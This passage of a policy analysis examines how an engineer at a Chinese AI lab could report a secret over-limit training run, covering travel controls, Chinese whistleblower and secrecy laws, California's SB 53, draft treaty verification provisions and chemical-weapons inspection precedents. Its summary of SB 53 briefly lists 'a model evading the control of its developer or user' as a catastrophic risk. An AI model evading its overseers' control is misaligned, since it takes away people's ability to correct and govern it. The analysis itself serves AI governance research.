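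The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, attributes the restrictions to the authorities' fears that researchers could leak sensitive technical information, that American companies could acquire valuable intellectual property, and that a foreign government could detain an executive as diplomatic leverage. The last fear has a precedent. In 2018 Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States, and she couldn't return to China for nearly three years.

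Fear of poaching is another reported motive. Reports that Beijing had kept senior AI engineers from travelling came amid concern that Western companies were hiring away top talent. The Next Web also states that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If so, officials are probably more worried about losing a few exceptional people than about a general exodus. 吳 reports that outside observers expect the authorities to cite personal safety when restricting families' travel, while the real aim is to stop whole households from fleeing.

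None of these motives concerns reports about a treaty, and no AI agreement exists. But an official would use the same controls to stop a researcher from giving a training method to Meta as to stop her from telling an inspectorate about a forbidden training run. Beijing could therefore keep restrictions that hinder insider reporting and honestly justify them on commercial grounds.

The restrictions may partly defeat their purpose by pushing some engineers to leave early. Bloomberg warns that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and moving abroad. Damien Ma of the research centre Carnegie China, quoted by Nusca, thinks "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent. People who leave early would be free to talk to an inspectorate, but they would know little about runs that started after they left.

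### What this does to insider reporting

The controls reportedly apply first to founders, executives and important researchers. These people are the most likely to know whether the company chose to do a run or Beijing ordered it, and foreign conferences used to invite them. If they must ask permission for each trip, an inspectorate loses its best chance to speak with them privately.

The engineer may not be on any travel restriction list, and the technicians who replace failed chips probably are not either. Those technicians could confirm that a large cluster had been busy for weeks, so Baker and colleagues' argument that large projects have many witnesses still holds despite the travel restrictions. But junior staff have fewer reasons to go abroad for work, so they would mostly travel on holiday, which becomes harder if their employer keeps their passports.

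The restrictions also make anyone who does travel more conspicuous. Suppose 40 people could have seen the logs, and 20 of them normally go abroad in a given three months. If the inspectorate then asked China about the run, investigators who suspected a meeting abroad would have 20 people to consider. If the restrictions had cut the number of travellers to two, investigators could put both under surveillance the same day. The approval forms would also show where each had been and the reason given.

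Insiders who can't travel have to meet foreigners in China or write to them. State security officers can watch a meeting in Beijing more easily than one abroad, and the inspector's visa application would show when he arrived and what he claimed to be doing. Written messages stay on devices that officers can inspect. The travel rules push people towards these two options without making either more dangerous.

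An insider who left China could still have family there. Under the reported approval rule, an executive on a business trip to Singapore might be unable to bring his wife and children over later. Without threatening anyone, officials could leave the family's application unanswered, and he would understand that their chance of joining him depended on his conduct. No report describes officials using the rule this way, and they may approve most family trips, but he would have to decide whether to speak out before he knew if his family could leave.

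Carlsson's point about the National Intelligence Law, that relatives in China can matter more than a person's citizenship, applies here too. The family rule would increase the pressure on the people it covers, because it could keep their spouses and children in the country as well as the parents who would probably have stayed anyway. An inspectorate could offer an executive a new home abroad, but his family could join him only if the Chinese authorities let them leave.

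For now, the engineer's husband could probably fly to Bangkok for a week without asking anyone. If she became important enough for an agency to add her to its list, they might both need permission.

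## Reporting to Chinese authorities

An insider who reports to a Chinese authority doesn't need a passport and avoids the offences that depend on an overseas recipient. China encourages some insider reports by offering rewards of up to a million yuan and penalising officials who reveal the informant's name. But it designed these reward schemes for reports about unsafe food and medicine, dangerous equipment and corrupt officials. Whether the engineer could use one depends on how officials interpret its terms and on who is responsible for the training run.

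### The constitutional right to complain

Article 41 of the National People's Congress' *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) gives citizens the right to report any state organ or state employee for breaking the law or neglecting their duties. The organ that receives the report must establish the facts, and nobody may suppress the report or retaliate. Citizens must not fabricate or distort facts to make a false accusation.

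Because a private laboratory is not a state organ, Article 41 would help the engineer in variant A, where the company is deceiving Beijing, only if officials had colluded with the company or ignored her. It fits variant B much better, where a state organ ordered the violation. But Article 51 forbids citizens to use their rights in ways that harm the interests of the state, Article 53 requires them to keep state secrets, and Article 54 forbids conduct that endangers the motherland's "security, honor or interests". Officials could easily say that revealing proof of a broken treaty violates all three articles. Chinese courts also don't overturn official decisions for violating the Constitution, so she would need to rely on a more specific rule.

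In March 2016 the Supreme People's Procuratorate and two ministries issued rules to protect people who report crimes by officials, such as bribery, embezzlement and malfeasance. According to Conventus Law (2016), the rules count dismissal, demotion and the unjustified refusal of an application as retaliation, and also protect close relatives. People who report can normally receive up to 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 for a significant contribution, and the Procuratorate can approve more. An official who retaliates can go to prison for up to seven years. Since 2018 supervisory commissions have investigated most such crimes in place of prosecutors, so a report would now usually go to a commission.

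These rules would be most useful in a case between the two variants, such as one where city officials discovered the run and hid it from Beijing because the laboratory was the district's biggest taxpayer. The engineer could then report the officials for malfeasance, and the central authorities would have a reason to listen.

### Rewards for insiders

In September 2019 the State Council's *国务院关于加强和规范事中事后监管的指导意见*, a set of opinions on supervising businesses, called for systems for "whistleblowers" (吹哨人) and internal informants. It promised large rewards and strict protection for people who report serious violations or "major hidden risks". The second category is promising for AI because it could cover a training run that staff considered dangerous, even if the run broke no legal limit.

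However, the opinions instruct ministries and local governments to build such systems, and don't give individuals a right to a reward or protection. Li (2019), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, points out that the opinions don't define "serious violation" or "major hidden risk". The details are in separate rules for each sector.

The broadest are the market regulator's reward measures, *市场监管领域重大违法行为举报奖励暂行办法*, in force since December 2021. They cover serious violations of the rules on food, drugs, industrial products and special equipment such as boilers and lifts. They also cover serious violations that carry regional or systemic risk, or that have a large social impact and gravely endanger people or property. An informant must identify the offender and supply key evidence the regulator did not already have. The regulator pays only after it has punished the offender or sent the case for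 prosecution.

The reward is 1%, 3% or 5% of the fine and confiscated proceeds, depending on the quality of the evidence and the seriousness of the case. Insiders can receive more if the local finance department agrees, but the reward is capped at a million yuan per case. If the engineer's company paid a fine of 10 million yuan and her report earned the top rate, she would get 500,000 yuan before any increase for insiders. That is five months' pay for someone earning 100,000 yuan a month, and might not make up for losing her job.

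She could report anonymously and still claim the money by agreeing on an identity code and password with the regulator. Officials who leak an informant's details or tip off the company face discipline or prosecution. But the measures apply only to matters within the market regulator's responsibilities, so they would cover an over-limit run only if China had given that regulator a role in enforcing the limit. Beijing's 2026 draft rules for the same scheme add pricing, pyramid selling and other subjects to the list.

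Other schemes are narrower. Arnold & Porter's *China Life Sciences 2025 Year in Review* (2026) describes a programme from May 2025 that rewards insiders who report significant safety problems with drugs and medical devices. In September 2025 the China Securities Regulatory Commission proposed new whistleblower rewards for major securities cases. The proposal would also raise the minimum penalty in a qualifying case from 100,000 yuan to 1 million. The scheme could apply to an AI company listed in mainland China that had lied to investors about a training run, but not to a private start-up.

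Li warns that an informant could be accused of two crimes. One is extortion, for instance if an employee demands money from the company in return for silence. The other is malicious accusation, which requires inventing facts to get someone prosecuted. The Criminal Law expressly excludes honest mistakes from the second offence, so an engineer who miscalculated the size of a training run would not be guilty of it, though she might have to convince the police that the error was honest.

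### Complaints about AI and networks

The Cybersecurity Law looks like a more natural route. Since 2017 it has let anyone report conduct that endangers network security to the Cyberspace Administration, the telecommunications regulator or the police. The recipient must keep the informant's identity confidential and forward any report that belongs to another department. But the law mainly covers attacks, intrusions, leaks and unreliable networks, so a report about a model trained to break into power stations would fit fairly well, but not one about an ordinary model that used too much computing power.

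The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new Article 20 on AI development and higher fines (Library of Congress, *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect*, 2026). Under the article, as quoted in 金's *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (2026), the state supports research, builds computing infrastructure, improves ethical rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives regulators a legal basis for paying attention to dangerous AI, and an insider could cite it when asking the Cyberspace Administration to investigate. However, Article 20 doesn't limit computing or protect employees.

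In a more typical case described in the same article, the Cyberspace Administration punished a Beijing company whose app secretly collected data on which other apps its users had installed. Officials could confirm the data collection by testing the app, but they would have to enter the laboratory and understand its scheduling software to confirm the engineer's report.

The 2023 generative AI measures also let users report a service that breaks the rules, but the complaint clause doesn't mention employees. Providers must run a complaints system and publish how it works. The measures exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a complaint about an unreleased model would probably fall outside them. In variant A, the company's false label might help her slightly, because it describes the run as a chatbot service, which the measures do regulate.

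| Route | A run over the limit | A run that seems dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 41 | Only if officials are at fault | The same |
| 2016 rules on officials' crimes | Only if the officials' conduct is criminal | The same |
| Market regulator's rewards | If that regulator enforces the limit | Possibly, if it involves a serious violation within the regulator's remit |
| Cybersecurity Law | Doubtful | Yes, if it threatens networks or data |
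| Generative AI measures | Probably not before release | Probably not before release |

An official could still accept a report that fits none of these. If an employee brought the Cyberspace Administration evidence that a company was hiding an enormous training run, somebody there would probably want to read it. But she wouldn't know beforehand which protections applied. The simplest remedy would be for China to write the AI agreement's limit into its own law, name the authority that enforces it, and extend the existing rules on confidentiality and retaliation to anyone who reports a breach.

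### Reporting inside the company

China has also been pushing companies to reward employees who report hazards internally. Liu (2024) writes in Legal Daily that the State Council's work-safety committee gave mines, chemical plants, transport companies and other high-risk businesses until June 2025 to set up reward systems, and businesses in all other sectors until the end of that year. In Liaoning province, 7,529 companies had already done so.

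The policy covers AI laboratories in principle, since they belong to the remaining sectors. But it concerns accident hazards, such as faulty wiring in a data center. The engineer might therefore be able to use it to report overheated chips, but not what was being trained on them.

Under the stock exchange's governance code, companies listed in Hong Kong, such as Tencent and SenseTime, should have a whistleblowing policy that lets staff raise concerns about any impropriety, in confidence, with the board's audit committee. A company that doesn't comply must explain why. DeepSeek is not listed, so the code doesn't apply to it. A director in Hong Kong counts as overseas under Chinese law, which complicates reporting by mainland staff. Sending the company's commercial records to its own director is probably lawful, but sending a state secret could raise the same legal question as sending it to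 a foreigner.

Li advises companies to encourage employees to report internally first, and thinks that whether someone did so should help distinguish a whistleblower from an extortionist. Reporting internally first makes sense if, for example, a supervisor has been falsifying expenses. But if the company's leaders are hiding a training run, an internal report gives them time to alter the logs and lets them know whom to watch.

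### If the company is deceiving Beijing

A domestic report is most promising in variant A. The company, perhaps without any official knowing, has exposed the government to an accusation of breaking a treaty. The authorities can also stop the run much faster than an international inspectorate could, and the trade-secret exception for reports to state organs should cover the engineer's evidence.

Keeping her name confidential would still be difficult. Few employees have seen the logs, so if investigators asked for the same six weeks of records, the company could tell roughly where the report came from. A careful regulator could inspect several laboratories at once and request a year of logs from each. A local office with little experience of AI might send the company a letter repeating what she had said.

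Even if everything went well for her, other countries might learn nothing. The authorities could stop the run, fine the company in private and leave the violation out of China's declarations. China would have enforced the AI agreement domestically, but the United States would have no new evidence that it had.

### If Beijing ordered the run

In variant B the report goes to the government that committed the violation. The official who receives it may not know that the government was responsible. A local cyberspace office might start an honest inquiry, then get a call from a ministry telling it to stop. By then the office would have the engineer's name, her evidence and her explanation of why the run was illegal.

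She would face less legal danger than if she had written to an inspectorate. But if the run was classified, she might have revealed it to an official who wasn't entitled to know, and a prosecutor could consider charging her under Article 398 of the Criminal Law. She could argue that she saw no secrecy mark and took her concern to the state, and it would be hard to portray her as disloyal.

The authorities could deal with her more gently by thanking her, telling her the matter was secret and putting her in a secret-related post, which would give them a legal reason to control her travel. If the inspectorate asked China about the run a month later, she would be the obvious person for state security officers to question first.

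The engineer cannot tell from the logs which variant she is in, so reporting to the Chinese authorities is also a way to find out. If they raid the company, she was in variant A. If they tell her to forget what she saw, she was probably in variant B, and reporting to anyone else has become much more dangerous. A rule that insiders must report to their own government first would therefore expose the people an AI agreement most needs to hear from, even though it sounds reasonable and governments would like it.

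### Li Wenliang

The best-known Chinese case of a professional punished for a true warning is Li Wenliang's. On 30 December 2019, Li, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told a private WeChat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS and were in isolation at his hospital. He asked the group not to spread the message, but screenshots soon circulated. The disease turned out to be COVID-19, caused by a close relative of the SARS virus.

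On 3 January 2020, Wuhan police made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a letter of reprimand (训诫书), which accused him of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed social order. He went back to work, caught COVID-19 and died on 7 February. DW's *China unveils new protections for health whistleblowers* reports that his death caused nationwide frustration with Beijing's handling of the outbreak.

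The National Supervisory Commission, the state's anti-corruption body, sent investigators to Wuhan the same day. On 19 March they reported that the police had issued the letter improperly and had not followed the correct procedure. The Wuhan police withdrew the letter, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers.

The reversal shows that the central government will sometimes side with an insider against local officials. But it took eleven weeks, and by then he had died and millions of people had mourned him online. An engineer who reported on something inside a data center would not have that public support, and the authorities could argue that even discussing her case would reveal secrets.

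Wuhan had the means to detect an outbreak. Yang (2026) writes that China entered 2019 with substantial laboratory capacity and a public-health establishment that had spent years preparing for the next pathogen. It also had the world's largest online system for reporting infectious diseases. Changhao (2025) writes in *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature, that key people in Hubei's health system nevertheless failed to report the new virus promptly or obstructed others who tried.

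### What the 2025 revision protects

The legislature revised the infectious-disease law on 30 April 2025, and the new text, *中华人民共和国传染病防治法*, took effect on 1 September. Its main protection for people who report outbreaks is one sentence in Article 51, which exempts a person or organisation from legal liability if an investigation rules out the outbreak they reported. The same article provides rewards for people who promptly report a new disease or a sudden one of unknown origin.

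The sentence doesn't mention good faith, so it should protect people who make careless mistakes as well as reasonable ones. But Article 111 allows a warning and a fine of up to 1,000 yuan for an individual who deliberately makes up or spreads false information about an outbreak, and the police can impose heavier penalties under other laws. Caixin Global's *China revises infectious disease law to better protect individual rights* (2025) and Changhao both read Article 51 as protecting people whose reports prove wrong, though Changhao adds that the report itself must be lawful.

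That condition matters because Article 48 directs reports to a nearby disease-control centre, a medical institution or a disease-control department. A WeChat group is none of these, even if its members are doctors. Article 51 would have protected Li Wenliang if he had told his hospital's infection-control staff, but it probably wouldn't cover the message that got him into trouble. His defence today would be that he didn't deliberately spread anything false, an argument he could already have made in 2020.

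It is also unclear whether "legal liability" includes discipline by an employer. Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at the same hospital, said the hospital's disciplinary office rebuked her severely after a test result she had shared began to circulate. Article 50 now forbids anyone from interfering with the reporting of an outbreak, and a hospital that does so can be fined up to 100,000 yuan. Article 98 requires the authorities to protect people who report violations of the law and to keep their details confidential. But the law does not expressly ban retaliation, and it has no procedure for dismissed doctors to get their jobs back.

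A second law from September 2025, on public health emergencies, requires medical institutions and staff on duty to report within two hours through the online system, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). Other people should report immediately to local authorities or disease-control agencies. Both laws are meant to get warnings to officials faster, and both leave officials in control of what the public is told.

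### Whether it could work for AI

Several parts of China's infectious-disease law would work well for AI. A similar law could require staff who run large computing clusters to report a suspected breach through a national online system within a fixed time, so that local officials couldn't hold back the report. It could also penalise managers who interfered. China could pass such a law without accepting any foreign idea of whistleblowing, because it already has one for disease.

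The protection for false alarms would be especially useful. The engineer's figure of 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations assumes that the chips ran at about 40% of their theoretical speed. If faults or slow connections between chips had held them to 25%, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁴, which is within the limit. She might not know the real percentage. Under a rule like Article 51, she could report what she had seen and let an inspector measure the rest, without risking a claim for damages if the run turned out to be within the limit.

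An epidemic, unlike a secret training run, eventually becomes visible because patients arrive at hospitals whether or not anyone has reported them. A government that hides an epidemic will probably face a worse outbreak later, so Beijing has a strong interest in hearing from doctors early. A government that ordered a secret training run, however, might keep it hidden for years. The infectious-disease law is therefore a good model for variant A but of little use in variant B.

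It would also miss military projects unless its drafters chose otherwise. Article 8 puts the Central Military Commission's health department in charge of disease control in the armed forces, under both the law and the Commission's own rules. Under an AI law with the same arrangement, a report about a military training run would go to the military.

### California's SB 53

The nearest American equivalent is *California SB 53* (2025), which regulates companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its whistleblower protections have applied since January 2026. The company in the example would not be covered if its largest run used 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a sixth of the threshold.

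The act forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who discloses certain information to the state's Attorney General, "a federal authority", a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear how many employees this definition includes. An engineer who repairs scheduling software might not qualify, and a contractor who replaces failed chips almost certainly wouldn't.

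She must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
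- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

Exceeding a treaty's computing limit would not be enough by itself. An older section of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government or law-enforcement agency, so it would help if Congress had put the limit into American law.

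The remedies are stronger than the Chinese ones. An employee can ask a court to block retaliation while her case continues, and can recover her lawyer's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors quarterly, except any director the report accuses.

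LawAI also finds weaknesses. California's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, against up to $1 million for other breaches of the act. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act if a reported danger breaks no law. A fully protected report in California could therefore lead to no action, whereas a Chinese regulator that took an interest could probably stop the run the same day.

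SB 53 has a version of variant B. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The act might not protect an employee who objected to a training run for the Pentagon, even if she reported to the Attorney General.

SB 53 does not protect reports to a foreign government, an international body or the press. The older Labor Code section doesn't specify which country's government agencies may receive a report. A lawyer could try to argue that it covers foreign agencies, but a court would probably take it to mean American ones. The Attorney General may pass employees' reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the act does not mention passing them to an inspectorate.

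## Reporting to an international body under a treaty

Neither California's law nor China's protects an employee who takes evidence to an international inspectorate. An AI agreement would have to create that protection, and China would then have to make it work inside its own legal system.

### What China and the United States have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, no known agreement binds China to limit AI development. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments' statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Wu (2026)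 reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

The incident channel connects governments, so the engineer couldn't use it. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, each country should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. A government that had ordered a forbidden training run would be unlikely to report itself. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

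After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The understanding concerns the use of AI in war, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without breaking it. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

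In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research and the dialogue gives governments a place to discuss it, but neither can limit training runs or send inspectors. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but China took no part in negotiating it and it does not limit computing power.

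### What the proposals offer an insider

Article X of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would protect anyone who in good faith gives credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation, including contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would also protect relatives whom the report puts at risk. Insiders could report to the agreement's technical body, anonymously if they wished, or through a domestic channel linked to it.

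Governments would have to prevent retaliation, which the draft defines to include dismissal, criminal action, imprisonment and restriction of movement. Confidentiality agreements could not block a report. States would also offer asylum and safe-conduct papers. The draft leaves open whether to pay people who report, because a government might see this as paying its citizens to defect.

On paper, this covers almost everything that could happen to the engineer. A prosecution under Article 111 of the Criminal Law would be a criminal action, and an exit ban would restrict her movement. But Article X doesn't specify how its protections relate to national secrecy laws. The draft includes an instruction for states to amend their statutes where necessary to punish forbidden research, but none to amend them to protect people who report it.

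The draft also has a serious flaw for anyone in variant B, where Beijing ordered the run. The technical body must give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. Article X also requires the body to protect informants' identities, but doesn't specify which rule prevails. Even with her name removed, the Chinese government would know roughly whom to look for if it received a report describing six weeks of scheduler logs. The drafters could fix this by exempting insider reports from the sharing rule, though the United States and China would each have to accept that the body had information they didn't.

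China could also stop the report from leading to an inspection. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected site at another state's request, would need the consensus of an Executive Council on which China would have a founding seat. The draft takes the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours.

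Baker and colleagues give people a larger role in verification than the draft does. Three of their six verification layers depend on personnel: whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer, fully built, could verify compliance alone. Their whistleblower programs would be narrow and non-public, so an insider would report to the verifying side and not to a newspaper. They say it is unclear how effective such programs would be, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal those accomplices are. They also outline options for protecting whistleblowers from state suppression, and Chinese secrecy law is one example of that problem.

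An earlier paper by Wasil and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), compared ten methods and grouped whistleblowers with satellites as methods that need little or no access from the suspected country. An inspectorate can receive a message without China's consent, but the Chinese government could still imprison the person who sends it.

More recent work deals with how such reporting would operate. Scher proposes anonymous channels, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants approved by a judge whom the host country has agreed to. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) draw lessons from past cases on running a dedicated office. Even a very well-run office could be an "overseas" recipient under Article 111.

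### What China already lets inspectors ask

China has let international inspectors into its chemical plants since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. It has hosted hundreds of visits to civilian factories and to sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons in the Second World War. An office in the industry ministry manages China's side of the work.

The convention gives inspectors the right to interview any of a facility's staff, but only with representatives of the inspected state in the room. Those representatives can object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, the inspectors send the question to the government in writing, and the government answers it. Inspectors can record a refusal in their report.

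The nuclear arrangements are looser. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China doesn't have to accept the safeguards that apply to countries without nuclear weapons. Under a voluntary agreement in force since 1989, it gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of only civilian facilities, and the agency picks some to inspect. China's additional protocol, in force since 2002, mainly concerns its nuclear dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons.

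| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks to inspectors | Staff of the inspected plant, with an official present | Mainly the operators of facilities that China has offered |
| Who authorises disclosure | The government, which can object to questions | The government, which also decides what to offer |
| How inspectors protect secrets | Graded classification, secrecy agreements, and limits on what they may see | Confidentiality duties for staff, with criminal penalties for leaks |
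| Whether an individual may report alone | No procedure or protection | No procedure or protection |

Anyone can write to either organisation. But as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* observes, neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the IAEA's safeguards would protect an informant from their own government if domestic law didn't.

The chemical inspections are still an encouraging precedent in one respect. Chinese employees have answered foreign inspectors' questions about commercial production for almost 30 years. The government authorises the visits, so the employees are not "illegally" providing information. The convention also lets a state protect unrelated secrets during a challenge inspection by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, and an AI laboratory would want similar protections.

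Suppose an inspector under similar rules asked the engineer, with an official from Beijing listening, whether any job on her cluster had passed 10²⁵ operations. In variant A, where the company is deceiving the government, she could answer truthfully, and both the inspectorate and Beijing would learn of the violation at once. That is better than reporting to the Cyberspace Administration, which might fix the problem quietly. In variant B, the government itself ordered the run, so she would be very unlikely to say yes in front of its official.

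Visits to declared sites also don't settle what happens elsewhere. The US State Department has said in recent compliance reports that it cannot certify China's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing concerns about military research on toxins and drug-based agents. The convention allows states to request a challenge inspection to address such doubts, but none did in its first 25 years. China would probably ask for something closer to the nuclear model for its military computing, and MIRI's draft already allows less physical access to sensitive data centers. If China got that, inspectors would have the least access to the sites where an insider would be most useful.

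### How a treaty would take effect in Chinese law

China's Constitution specifies who ratifies treaties but not whether a treaty overrides a statute. The State Council negotiates treaties, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify the important ones. Under a 1990 law on treaty-making, these include any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese statutes. An AI agreement that allowed citizens to give secrets to foreigners would therefore need the Standing Committee's approval.

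Article 30 of the 2023 Foreign Relations Law requires the state to perform its treaty obligations in good faith and forbids treaties that contravene the Constitution. Article 31 requires the state to take "appropriate measures" to implement and apply treaties, but doing so must not harm the country's sovereignty, security or public interests.

The engineer could cite both articles, but neither gives her a right she could rely on in court. Article 30 puts the duty on the state. Article 31 lets the authorities choose the measures, and its second sentence gives them a reason to refuse a particular disclosure. The Constitution also obliges citizens to keep state secrets, and an official could cite Article 30 to argue that no treaty may release citizens from that duty. That argument is weak, since the legislature defines state secrets by statute and could narrow the definition. International law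 wouldn't excuse China for breaking the treaty on such grounds, but the judges in the engineer's case would apply the Criminal Law.

Chinese courts apply some treaties directly, mostly in commercial disputes with a foreign element, such as those over contracts under the UN convention on the sale of goods. Under several statutes, a treaty prevails if it differs from the statute, but the State Secrets Law and Article 111 have no such clause. A defence lawyer's best argument would be that a disclosure under a ratified treaty isn't "illegal", but no defendant has tested this.

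China usually turns a treaty's technical duties into domestic rules. For example, the State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, and the responsible ministry added details. These rules rank below the Criminal Law, so they would be a poor way to create an exemption from it. An amendment to the Criminal Law by the Standing Committee would be much safer. The committee has passed at least a dozen amendments since 1997, so another would be ordinary legislative work if the leadership wanted it. The committee could also issue a formal interpretation stating that reports under the agreement aren't "illegal", which would have the same force and take less drafting.

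Weak treaty wording would require little of China. The UN Convention against Corruption, which China joined in 2006, asks states only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption in good faith to the competent authorities. China could comply with a similar provision in an AI agreement by pointing to its existing hotlines.

### The changes a safe channel would need

The State Secrets Law already permits approved transfers abroad and disclosures that another law requires, but in both cases an organisation must release the information. Allowing an individual to report to an international body would take at least five further changes.

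1. A statutory right to disclose, perhaps with a duty. The law should list what an insider may report, such as a site's location, the dates of a run, the number of chips and the total computing used. A duty has an advantage over a right, because someone who obeys a legal obligation is harder to portray as disloyal. But it would also let the authorities punish her for having kept quiet, including during the weeks when she was still checking her figures.

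2. An exemption from Article 111. It should cover unmarked material and prevent officials from classifying the information afterwards, as they did with Xue Feng's oil database. Exempting her from Article 111 alone would leave the offences of espionage, disclosing state secrets and supplying trade secrets overseas, along with the administrative penalties in the Counter-Espionage Law and the data rules. The exemption therefore has to apply to the act of reporting, whatever offence a prosecutor chooses.

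3. A named lawful recipient. Chinese law should identify the inspectorate and state that neither it nor its staff can count as an espionage organisation or its agents. Otherwise officials could treat its staff as they reportedly treated the Japanese diplomats in Dong Yuyu's case.

4. A way to reach the recipient. This could be a right to travel, but approval rules and passport custody make that slow and conspicuous. Regular access for inspectors to the laboratory would be simpler, with a private room and a means of contact that the employer doesn't run.

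5. A bar on retaliation. It should bind employers and officials and protect relatives. The inspectorate would need the right to see the person again six months or two years later, because a dismissal or an exit ban may come well after the report.

The list in the first item could be short. If the engineer may say that a certain cluster ran a certain job for six weeks, the inspectorate can ask the company for the logs under the agreement. She wouldn't have to copy anything, and the government could protect the laboratory's training methods through the same procedures it uses at chemical plants. This would be a much smaller exception for China to accept than letting staff send out whatever documents they thought relevant. But a company with a few days' warning could alter the logs before the inspectors saw them.

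America's Espionage Act would need a matching exemption, so both governments might find it easier to accept an exemption for four facts about a training run than one for whistleblowing in general.

### Whether a cheating state would honour the exemption

A government willing to break a treaty by ordering a secret run would have little reason to spare the person who exposed it. Officials could say that her report went beyond the permitted facts, or charge her with something unrelated to the report.

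China's treatment of Cao Shunli shows how the second method works. Cao campaigned for citizens to have a say in China's reports to the UN Human Rights Council, whose review procedure accepts information from outside government. In September 2013 officers stopped her at Beijing airport on her way to a training course in Geneva. The authorities held her on suspicion of a public-order offence rather than a secrets offence, so an exemption from Article 111 would have been irrelevant. She became gravely ill in custody and died in hospital in March 2014. The government denied mistreating her.

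The objection therefore holds for a lone insider in variant B. It is much weaker in variant A, where Beijing is itself being deceived and has no reason to punish her, although a company or an overzealous local office might still use the secrecy laws against her. It is also weaker when only part of the government is cheating, since a ministry or military unit might have started the run without the leadership's approval. A clear statute would then give other officials grounds to take her side.

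Written law can occasionally protect an insider who reveals what a state wants to hide. In 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in a Moscow newspaper that Russia had continued to develop a new class of nerve agents, later known as Novichok, while it was negotiating the chemical weapons ban. The security service arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with disclosing state secrets. His lawyers argued that Russia's new constitution did not allow the state to rely on the unpublished secrecy lists used against him. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. But Russia was unusually open at the time, with a lively press and a government that wanted Western support. China's secrecy lists are also unpublished, and its courts have never rejected a prosecution on such constitutional grounds.

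An exemption would also make punishing an insider riskier for the government. Under MIRI's draft, mistreating an insider is itself a violation, so other countries could complain about her arrest even if they couldn't yet prove that the run she reported took place. They could do this only if the inspectorate knew who she was. An anonymous source is less likely to be discovered but has almost no protection if she is, because no one outside the country can tell that the engineer who disappeared was the source.

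### Interviewing everyone

Inspectors could interview all the relevant staff on a fixed schedule instead of relying on volunteers. An engineer with something to report would then have an ordinary reason to be alone with an inspector, as would her colleagues, and she would not have to initiate contact, travel or send a message.

The number of people to interview is manageable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts 199 named authors on DeepSeek's V3 paper, 177 contributors on Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 authors on Moonshot's Kimi K2, 544 in all. Ten teams, each doing four interviews a day, could see them all in 14 working days. Inspectors should also interview technicians and data-center contractors, who can see which machines are busy and have less of a stake in the model, though this might double or triple the work.

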